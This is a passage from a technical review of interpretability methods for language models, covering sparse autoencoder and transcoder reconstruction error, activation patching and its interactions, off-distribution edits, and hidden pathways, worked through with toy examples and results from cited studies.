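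An average KL over ordinary text can miss this too, since it doesn't show what happens on the experiment's prompts. The better check is to insert the unedited reconstruction on those prompts and record the change in the quantity the experiment will measure. If the preference for Sacramento over Austin rises by 2 units with the unedited reconstruction and by 5 with the California edit, it is wrong to attribute all 5 to the edit.

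Small output damage also doesn't show that an SAE has learned the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. On both loss and KL, these SAEs came close to fully trained SAEs of a common type and sometimes beat them.

Other tests of SAE quality also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of these tests. The two tests that did worst remove features and measure the effect on a simple classifier. With some common settings, their scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, one of them ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Squared reconstruction error distinguished between SAEs more consistently than any of the audited tests, but it measures only the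 distance between the original and reconstructed vectors.

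## Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error when editing

A researcher who edits a reconstruction can insert the edited reconstruction alone, which drops the reconstruction error e, or keep e with an error-preserving edit. The measured effect can depend on this choice and on which run the researcher uses for comparison.

### One edit, three effects

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (a, b), and the later layers compute the output max(0, a + 2b − 4). On some prompt the activation is (3, 1), so the output is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. An SAE captures a but misses b, so its reconstruction is (3, 0). A researcher wants to know how the output changes when a rises from 3 to 5. The table gives the output of the four possible runs.

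| | a = 3 | a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error kept (b = 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Error dropped (b = 0) | 0 | 1 |

Comparing the edited reconstruction with the ordinary run gives 1 − 1 = 0, as if a had no effect, because the effects of raising a and deleting b happen to cancel. This comparison is useful to someone who plans to run the network with the edited reconstruction in place, but not to someone who wants to know what a does.

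Comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one gives 1 − 0 = +1. Neither run contains b, so the difference comes from a alone, but it is the effect of a in a network from which b has been removed.

With the error kept, the effect of raising a in the ordinary run, with b unchanged, is 3 − 1 = +2. This comparison is usually the best test of an influence claim, because such a claim is about the ordinary run.

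The +1 and the +2 differ because the output can't fall below zero. Without b, the sum a + 2b − 4 starts at −1, so half of the increase in a only brings the sum up to zero. With b, the sum starts at 1, so the whole increase raises the output. If the later layers were linear, with output a + 2b − 4, both comparisons would give +2. The comparison with the ordinary run would still give 0, because deleting b would lower the output by 2 and cancel the gain from a.

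Inserting the unedited reconstruction first, as a check, does not always reveal the problem. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) instead. The output is 0 with or without b, so the reconstruction seems harmless. But raising a by 2 increases the output to 1 if the researcher keeps the error, and leaves it at 0 if the researcher drops it.

Published methods differ on whether to keep the error. When Ameisen and colleagues edit a transcoder feature, they change only that feature's contribution to the MLP outputs, which keeps the error. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) edits features in image generators and replaces the edited MLP's output with its transcoder's output, which drops the error at that layer.

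### Interaction between the edit and the error

The gap between +2 and +1 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of a depends on b. The four runs in the table give its size as 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary activation patching contains the same kind of term.

They compare two ways of patching a component between an ordinary prompt and a corrupted one. A researcher can put the component's corrupted output into the ordinary run and see how much the answer suffers, or put its ordinary output into the corrupted run and see how much the answer recovers. The two effects differ by exactly the interaction between the component and the rest of the network:

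effect in the ordinary run = effect in the corrupted run + interaction.

The same arithmetic applies to an SAE edit if we treat the edit as the component and the reconstruction error as the rest of the network. In the example, 2 = 1 + 1.

Their main test case is how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measure the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one in logits, the scores that the final step turns into probabilities. One attention head copies the right name to the output. Putting its ordinary output into a corrupted run raises the preference by 2.575, but putting its corrupted output into an ordinary run lowers it by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. This head has the largest effect of all 144 heads in corrupted runs but only the twelfth largest in ordinary ones.

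By contrast, heads that detect the repeated name matter in an ordinary run but have almost no effect when patched into a corrupted one, because they contribute only when certain other heads are active.

Either keeping or dropping the reconstruction error can make an SAE feature look less important than it is. If the feature works together with something the SAE misses, dropping the error makes the feature look useless. If the error contains a backup for the feature, keeping the error can make the feature look unimportant, because the backup replaces the feature's effect when the researcher turns it off.

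For smooth later layers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive a limit on the size of the interaction. For an SAE edit it becomes

|interaction| ≤ (length of the edit) × (length of the error) × (maximum curvature),

where curvature measures how quickly the slope of the output changes as the activation moves. If the later layers are linear over the relevant range, the curvature is zero and so is the interaction. Making the edit smaller also reduces the interaction, but it generally reduces the effect of the edit in the same proportion. A researcher who worries that the error distorts a result by 50% therefore can't expect a smaller edit to fix it.

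The interaction is small in some settings. On prompts that differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two kinds of patching rank GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the task with the names, the correlation falls to about 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it, because it shows whether a component's effect depends on the state of the others. For an SAE edit, the four runs in the table are enough to measure it.

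### Error nodes and the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues keep the error throughout the network in what they call a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They first run the original network on the prompt and record three things:

- the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others
- the denominators that the network uses to rescale its activations
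- the transcoder's error at every layer and position

The local replacement model replaces the MLPs with the transcoder, adds the recorded errors to the transcoder's outputs, and freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. The input to each feature is then a weighted sum of the earlier features' activations, the recorded errors and the token vectors. This makes it possible to draw an attribution graph, in which each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

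The local replacement model reproduces the original network's output exactly on that prompt, but this is true by construction. If an MLP outputs y and the transcoder predicts ŷ, adding the error gives ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y. A transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as well, since the error would then be y itself.

In the graph, each recorded error appears as an error node, which has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, because the error is a constant. Anyone tracing an answer back has to stop at these nodes. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, that the model refuses. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show where the features involved in the refusal came from.

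Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the input tokens' influence on the output that doesn't pass through an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. If a path has three steps and errors supply 10% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

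*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, which raises the replacement score by 0.04 over a similar transcoder with the same number of active features overall.

Freezing the attention patterns can also hide the most interesting part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier word "Sally", but it takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt".

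Freezing other features can also change the result of an edit. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because the model is about to output "accountant". When they multiplied the "accountant" features by five in cases where Qwen-3 models had failed, the models were much more likely to choose "an". With all other features frozen, the same kind of edit did harm about as often as it helped. The first experiment measures the features' total effect, while the second measures only their direct effect on the output.

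Once someone edits a feature, the local replacement model may no longer match the original. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, so the recorded error is 3. If an edit in an earlier layer lowers the transcoder's prediction to 5, the local model still adds the recorded error and returns 5 + 3 = 8. The real MLP might also return 8, but it could return something quite different because the transcoder's error would generally change with the edit.

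Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making matching changes in both models, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over later layers. The effects differed more in size than in direction, possibly because the local model's denominators were frozen.

### The full replacement model

The full replacement model drops the errors at every layer and computes attention as usual. This is a much harder test, because transcoder features trained only on the original network's activations now receive activations that earlier transcoder outputs have distorted.

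On this test, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on an 18-layer research model, not on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas experiment. They used a 10-million-feature transcoder, their largest for the research model. They included only prompts where the original model's top token was correct but had a probability below 80%. This left out easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

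The transcoder's reconstruction error averaged only about 11.5% of the variance, so modest errors can do a lot of damage when they accumulate over many layers, as in the 50% figure. For Haiku, the error was larger, at 21.7%.

The newer scores from *CLT-Forge* and *Cross-Layer TopK* describe graphs that include error nodes, not the predictions of a model run without the error terms, so they don't show that agreement has risen to 80% or more. Image classification provides a more comparable test. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer performed close to the original when transcoders replaced only its last few MLPs, but worse when they replaced every layer at every position.

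Dropping all the errors tests whether the transcoder's features are sufficient to produce the behaviour. If the full replacement model answers "Austin", it does so without the unexplained constants. But a different answer wouldn't show that the features are irrelevant in the original network, because the missing parts may have been necessary as well.

### The case against keeping the error

An error-preserving edit matches influence claims better, but it assumes that the error from the original prompt can stay the same while the feature changes. Suppose that in the two-coordinate example, b always equals a − 2 on ordinary inputs. When a is 3, b is 1, as before. When a is 5, b is 3, and the output is 5 + 6 − 4 = 7. If the earlier layers raised a from 3 to 5 by themselves, the output would therefore rise by 6. The error-preserving edit raises it by only 2 because it leaves b at 1.

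As with overlapping features, the better answer depends on whether b is a second cause or part of the intended change. If the network uses both a and b to represent California, the edit has changed only one of them and left the other at its value for Texas. The network never produces the resulting activation, (5, 1), and later layers may respond to it unusually.

The error can also contain part of the feature that the researcher wants to remove. Suppose the network represents Texas with a value of 10 along some direction, and the SAE captures 7, leaving 3 in the error. Setting the SAE's Texas feature to zero leaves those 3 in place, and if later layers need only 2 to produce "Austin", the answer doesn't change. The researcher might wrongly conclude that Texas had no influence.

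In this example, setting the feature to −3 instead of 0 would remove the remaining Texas content. Such leftover content may be one reason experiments like the Dallas one need negative values, since Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their edits capture only part of the mechanism. But a researcher doesn't know how much content is left over, and a value that is too negative does more than remove it.

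Inserting the edited reconstruction avoids both problems, but it deletes everything else the SAE missed. A useful compromise would be to run the California edit with the original error, with no error, and with the error from the Oakland prompt, and to compare each run with an unedited run that handles the error the same way. If the edit raises the probability of Sacramento by a similar amount in all three cases, the choice matters little. If the results differ a lot, the part of the activation that the SAE misses is important for this answer, and a claim about the California feature alone is hard to defend.

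### The same outputs from a different computation

A transcoder with no error on a prompt may still compute its output differently from the MLP it replaces. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input exactly, using two neurons per input, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost the same features.

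Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and all the others equal to 0. The transcoder developed an extra feature that detects the repeated example and produces the right output for it. The original network has no such feature and treats the example like any other. The transcoder memorises the example because training penalises active features, and memorising it activates one feature instead of three.

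For instance, the extra feature could have the value max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and add that value to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated example its value is 1, so the outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. But if x₁ falls to 0.5, the original network gives (0.5, 1, 1). The feature's value also falls to 0.5, so the transcoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) unless other features become active and compensate. The transcoder thus wrongly implies that the second and third outputs depend on the first input.

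Keeping the reconstruction error doesn't help here, because the error is zero on the repeated example. Editing the extra feature and patching the result into the original network would still have a real effect, so a claim about the edited network could be true. But it would be false to say that the original network computes its answer by recognising this example.

A possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its outputs. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as preliminary. A perfect match may be undesirable in a real model, because neurons that serve several features add small entries to the Jacobian that are irrelevant to the current input.

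Cross-layer transcoders can fail in another way, because their features can write directly to much later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a toy model of logical operations, where the true computation is known. The transcoder can match the model's behaviour while replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations.

Ameisen and colleagues saw a related effect on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. Collapsing the chain makes the graph easier to read but may hide real steps in the model's computation.

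For the Dallas prompt, this kind of distortion would tend to hide the step through Texas rather than create a false one. It therefore gives little reason to doubt that the Texas feature is there, but the shortcut from Dallas to Austin may be weaker in Haiku itself than it appears.

### Reconstruction and replacement can come apart

As with SAEs, a small transcoder error doesn't guarantee a small effect on the model's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that one method can reconstruct an MLP's output better than another but work worse as a replacement for the MLP. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, around 50 per token, and set the rest to zero, rather than learning new features. This worked badly by itself. They then trained a linear correction for the MLP's output and compared the result with transcoders on Gemma, Qwen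 and Llama models.

The corrected neurons were much worse at reconstructing the MLP's output, but when they replaced the MLPs, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was lower than with transcoders. Adding more terms to the correction improved the reconstruction without improving the predictions. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to help them match the vector without affecting what the model does. (The comparison does favour the neurons somewhat, because the training of the correction included the KL divergence, which standard transcoder training does not.)

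Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 alone, and they were also less likely to reappear in a transcoder retrained from a different random start. The neuron-like features made up less than a tenth of the dictionary but more than half of all feature activations.

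This is evidence against treating an arbitrary transcoder feature as part of the network's own computation, but it doesn't show that neurons are always the better choice. The researchers found a transcoder feature that actually responded to the phrase for about 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, and found such a neuron for almost none of them. Transcoders may be picking up specific concepts that the network spreads over many neurons.

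The replacement score is also an unreliable guide to how well a replacement model reproduces the original model's predictions. Graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than those built from Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, even though the corrected neurons reproduced the predictions better.

Neither a low reconstruction error nor a low KL divergence shows how the replacement will respond to an edit. The Jacobian is more informative because it describes responses to small changes, but many experiments scale features to several times their original values. For edits that large, the researcher has to make the same change in the original network and the replacement and compare the effects.

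## When leaving the natural distribution matters

A researcher can specify an edit exactly, hold other features fixed, keep the reconstruction error, and still put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Unnaturalness alone isn't a flaw, because experimenters create unnatural states on purpose.

### Experiments break correlations on purpose

*Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) gives the example of a barometer. Suppose that in some region, atmospheric pressure is the only cause of both storms and the barometer's reading. The reading then correlates with storms, although neither causes the other. To test whether the reading causes storms, an experimenter sets the dial to a high or low reading at random and nails it in place. The correlation disappears, which shows that the reading does not cause storms. The experiment needs combinations that might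 never occur otherwise, such as a high reading at low pressure.

By the same logic, it's no objection to the Sacramento experiment that ordinary runs never combine "Dallas" with strong California features.

Observational studies have trouble with combinations of treatment and patient type that never occur. To estimate the effect of surgery on people with large tumours, a researcher needs data on some who had surgery and some who didn't. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, or overlap, and write it as P(A = a | L = l) > 0 for every treatment a under comparison and every type of patient l. If doctors operate on every large tumour, positivity fails, and any estimate of how those patients would fare without surgery is an extrapolation.

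A patching experiment doesn't need positivity, because the researcher creates the missing case and runs it. Haiku's answer "Sacramento" is an observation from the patched run, and the researcher extrapolates only when using that run to explain ordinary ones.

Woodward's notion of invariance makes this step more precise. A relationship is invariant over a range of changes if it still holds when someone intervenes within that range. The range can be wide or narrow, and the relationship can fail outside it. For example, a spring might stretch by 1 cm per kilogram up to 5 kg and lose its shape at 20 kg. Hanging 20 kg from it is a good experiment on how it behaves under that load, but the result is a poor guide to how it behaves under 2 kg.

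Suppose a feature f in a network takes values between 0 and 8 on ordinary inputs, and the later layers compute 5·max(0, f − 10). The output is then 0 on every ordinary input, whatever the value of f. A researcher who sets f to 12 gets an output of 10. This result correctly describes the edited network, but it would be wrong to conclude that f influences the output on ordinary inputs. The intervention was well defined and had no side effects, but it tested f above 10, where its relationship to the output is different.

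### How far patches go

Grant and colleagues show that patching part of an activation can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside it, about 1.41r from the origin. If the two points are instead picked uniformly at random from the disc, only about one swap in ten lands outside.

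They also prove a general theorem about sets that are closed under swaps, meaning that replacing any of one member's coordinates with another member's always gives a member of the set. Such a set must contain every combination t₁, t₂, …, t_d of the values its coordinates take individually. To see why, start with a member whose first coordinate is t₁. Copying t₂ into it from a member whose second coordinate is t₂ gives another member of the set, and repeating this for the remaining coordinates gives the whole combination. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

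This is positivity in geometric form, since in a box every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the others. If the natural activations form any other convex shape, such as a ball or a tilted box, some swap produces an activation outside that shape. The theorem also applies to DAS, which swaps coordinates after a rotation, but the box then has to line up with the rotated axes. The theorem doesn't show how far outside the shape a swap goes or whether later layers respond. Copying a whole activation from another run can't produce a vector outside the shape, though the network may never have combined that vector with the activations at the other positions.

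Grant and colleagues used 2,000 vectors to measure how far SAE reconstructions shift from natural activations at layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. The reconstructions were further from a sample of natural activations than other natural activations were. Mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two groups' average activations, and a version of DAS also produced shifts. Grant and colleagues stress that a shift alone doesn't invalidate a method.

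The absence of a shift wouldn't be conclusive either. If an SAE reconstructed the Dallas activation as the Oakland one and vice versa, the distance between the original and reconstructed distributions would be zero, even though both reconstructions would be wrong.

Some interventions are much larger than natural changes in activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied steering vectors based on average activations. In a Qwen and a Llama model, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and they produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect. Steering had little effect when scaled down to the size of a natural change. Replacing the activation at the steered layer alone produced less than 2% of the gain from patching through all the remaining layers. The steering therefore worked without recreating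 the state the network would naturally have been in.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions on Gemma 3 stayed within natural variation. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. For pairs of natural activations, the middle 90% of cosines lay between 0.997 and 1.000, and the middle 90% of length ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. The 0.99 threshold is too loose to confirm this, since a cosine of 0.992 would pass it but fall outside the natural interval. A measure that hardly varies between inputs may also mostly reflect a large component that they all share, such as a massive activation. The paper's better argument is that similar shifts at other positions did not have the same effect. That makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, although a hidden pathway could still be specific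 to one position.

### Harmless departures

An unnatural activation doesn't undermine a claim about the output if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh, so the patch has no effect. For example, if the next layer depends only on h₁ + h₂, adding (5, −5) to the activation changes nothing later in the network.

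Grant and colleagues extend this idea to everything after the patch. They call a change behaviourally null if adding it leaves the output the same for every activation in a given set. The large but fairly harmless errors of end-to-end SAEs are presumably close to behaviourally null.

Even a null change can affect claims about individual coordinates. Adding (5, −5) raises h₁'s contribution to the sum by 5 and lowers h₂'s by 5. The sum is still right, but a researcher who wants to know how much each coordinate normally contributes would get the wrong answer.

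A departure from the natural distribution can also be harmless because it doesn't cross a decision boundary. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate b, and b usually rises with another coordinate a. Natural activations (a, b) might include (1, 0.5) and (3, 1.5). Copying b from the first activation into the second gives (3, 0.5). The network may never produce this combination, but b is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

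This patch is useful because it is unnatural. In ordinary runs, a and b rise together, so a researcher can't tell whether the size of b matters, but the patch separates them. For reasons like this, Grant and colleagues argue that no one can list all the harmless departures from the natural distribution without first specifying the claim being tested.

### A hidden pathway in four dimensions

To show how a departure can be harmful, Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

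- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The average class-A activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B activation is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which mean-difference patching adds to each class-B activation to turn it into class A.

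| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ patched = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ patched = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch gives both class-B activations a positive score, an apparent success in each case, but B₁'s score comes entirely from unit 3, which is 0 on every natural activation. Unit 3 is a hidden pathway that the network never uses to recognise class A without the patch.

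The hidden pathway is active in only one of the two patched cases. With B₂, the hidden units have the values (0.25, 0, 0), the same as for A₁, so everything after the hidden layer matches an ordinary class-A run even though the patched activation is unnatural. The same intervention can therefore be misleading on one input and fairly harmless on another, and an average success rate would hide the difference.

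Unit 3 becomes active because the patch sets h₄ to −0.5, while its natural values are 0 and 1. Suppressing a transcoder feature by giving it a negative value, as in the Dallas experiment, carries a similar risk.

A weaker patch wouldn't help in this network. If the researcher adds α times the difference to B₁, unit 3 becomes active once α exceeds 2/3, unit 2 once α exceeds 1, and unit 1 once α exceeds 2. At every strength between 2/3 and 1, only the hidden pathway makes the score positive.

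### Why the convex hull is not the natural distribution

Grant and colleagues check their example by moving the patched activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural class-A activations, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. The positive score then disappears. They take this as confirmation that leaving the natural distribution had produced the effect.

The hull here is the line segment between A₁ and A₂. Its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the nearest point to both patched activations. At the midpoint, unit 1 is 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0, unit 2 is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and unit 3 is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the score is 0.

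But the midpoint lies between two natural class-A activations, and the network doesn't assign it to class A, so the check can't show that a hidden pathway was responsible. The check also removes the effect for B₂, where unit 3 was never active. A more direct check is to hold unit 3 at 0, its value in every ordinary run. This lowers the score for the patched B₁ from 0.5 to 0 and leaves the score for the patched B₂ at 0.25.

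A mixture of two natural activations can be unnatural. For instance, the midpoint between an activation for Dallas and one for Oakland may not represent any city the network has learned.

Only the exact midpoint of the segment scores 0, but that midpoint is the class average, which mean-difference patching targets. More of the segment would fail if the network required a clear margin. For example, if class A needed a score above 0.1, 30% of the segment would fail.

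### Changes that appear only in other contexts

A hidden pathway can be active without changing the answer in the context a researcher tests. Grant and colleagues call the result a dormant behavioural change. They add a third class, C, to their small network and a context value c that comes from elsewhere. The class with the highest score wins, and ties go to the class listed first:

- A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
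- B = 0.25
- C = unit 3 + c − 1

With the patched B₁, unit 3 is 0.5 and the other two units are 0. Classes A and B both score 0.25, and C scores c − 0.5. The network outputs A by tie-break when c is at most 0.75, and C when c is larger.

Without the patch, unit 3 is 0 and C scores c − 1, which exceeds B's constant score of 0.25 only when c is above 1.25. (Grant and colleagues give the limit as 1, which leaves out B's score.) When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network therefore outputs C where no ordinary run would. A researcher who tested the patch only at c = 0 would see the expected answer, A, and no sign of a problem.

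Causal relationships outside neural networks can also depend on context. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* discusses a woman called Samantha, who lives in a society where racism connects her genes to whether she can read. Changing her genes would change her literacy, but only because of the racism.

In the Dallas experiment, the California edit might work on the tested sentence but produce something strange if the prompt asked for a governor or were in French. That would count against a mechanism claim, which also covers untested prompts, but wouldn't affect the claim about what the edited network outputs on the tested prompt. Grant and colleagues recommend testing whether interventions are sensitive to context, but they accept that nobody can test every context.

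### Cancelling pathways and the subspace illusion

A patch can also give a misleading result without activating a normally inactive unit. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄. On ordinary inputs, h₁ always equals h₂, so the first two terms cancel and the output depends only on h₃ and h₄. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The sign flips, which makes h₂ appear to determine it. Copying h₁ and h₂ together gives (3, 3, 1, 1), and the output stays at 1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks.

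Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, had already described a related problem with patches along a single direction v. Such a patch copies the activation's component along v from one run to another and leaves the rest unchanged. It works only if the two runs differ along v and later layers respond to that difference. A direction v can meet these conditions by combining two unrelated parts, one that varies between inputs but does not affect later layers, and another that affects later layers but hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

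Their toy network turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value h₃ carries x to the output. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ would affect the output but is always 0 in normal runs. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch along the direction (1, 1, 0) with a run on x = 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's normal output for x = 5, but the change comes entirely through h₂, and h₃ still has its old value.

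Patching h₃ directly gives (1, 0, 5), and the network also outputs 5. This vector is unnatural too, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal in ordinary runs. It is about 2.8 from the nearest natural activation, while the misleading patch is about 2.4 away. A researcher who favored the patch closer to the natural activations would therefore choose the wrong explanation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as Vaidyanathan and colleagues. They used DAS to find two directions that carry the order of the names, one in an MLP that earlier research had not linked to this task and one in the residual stream. They then repeated each patch using only the part of the direction that later weights can read.

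| Patch | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of the residual stream direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model now prefers the other name on average. Patching the whole MLP activation made the preference slightly stronger, while patching one direction within it cut the preference by almost half. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later weights map to zero. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test. The longer 2023 version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives the MLP direction's loss of effect as the main reason to call the MLP result an illusion.

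Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They object that a patch that flips only about 4% of answers has found no relevant structure, so it shouldn't fool anyone. The fall in preference can look large even when little changes. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 small gets more than 90% of these sentences right, so its preferences are presumably much stronger than in this example.

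Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion in factual recall, but Wu and colleagues point out that Makelov's team trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only reproduce the answer from the other run. Makelov and colleagues themselves suggest that the illusion is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, the h₃ direction is (0, 0, 1), and its readable part, meaning the part that affects the output, is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the readable part changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. They add that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the readable part to length 1, and they expect this to make the result worse. In this example, rescaling improves the result, and the patch restores the output to 5. But the misleading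 direction has the same readable part after rescaling, so it passes too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. So the test can't identify the genuine direction in the toy network with or without rescaling, though it did separate the two directions in GPT-2.

The two groups agree that this MLP carries little information about the order of the names. They disagree mostly about whether DAS would have misled a careful user. Wu and colleagues require a high rate of flipped answers, a standard that would have excluded the MLP direction.

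Liu and Chen show that this standard isn't always enough. They planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on all test prompts, then trained DAS on the modified models. In one set of runs on a task about "he" and "she" in GPT-2 small, DAS flipped about 91% of answers. In about 90% of those flips, the planted pathway supplied more than half of the final preference.

That experiment doesn't show how often such pathways arise naturally. To look for them in unmodified models, Liu and Chen limited later neurons to the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer. Under this limit, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches lost an amount of preference larger than the typical preference in an ordinary run. They also prevented DAS from using its original direction or the direction of greatest variance in the activations. In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted DAS still succeeded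 on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that networks spread genuine information over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 restricted successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons.

These low rates rule out only some hidden pathways. The same test caught 80% to 94% of the misleading successes when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of their ordinary ranges, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural. None of the patches inserted a learned reconstruction, so the rate for edited SAE or transcoder features could be quite different.

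## Tests that separate natural mechanisms from artifacts

To find out whether any test can show that a patched network reached its answer in the ordinary way, researchers need patches for which they already know whether it did. Liu and Chen created such patches by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, which differed in model, task, patched position, pathway type and random seed.

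### Planting a hidden pathway

The benchmark has two tasks. In the pronoun task, the model continues a sentence like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the verb task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". The margin is the difference between the two answers' logits, so its sign shows which answer the model favors and its size shows how strongly.

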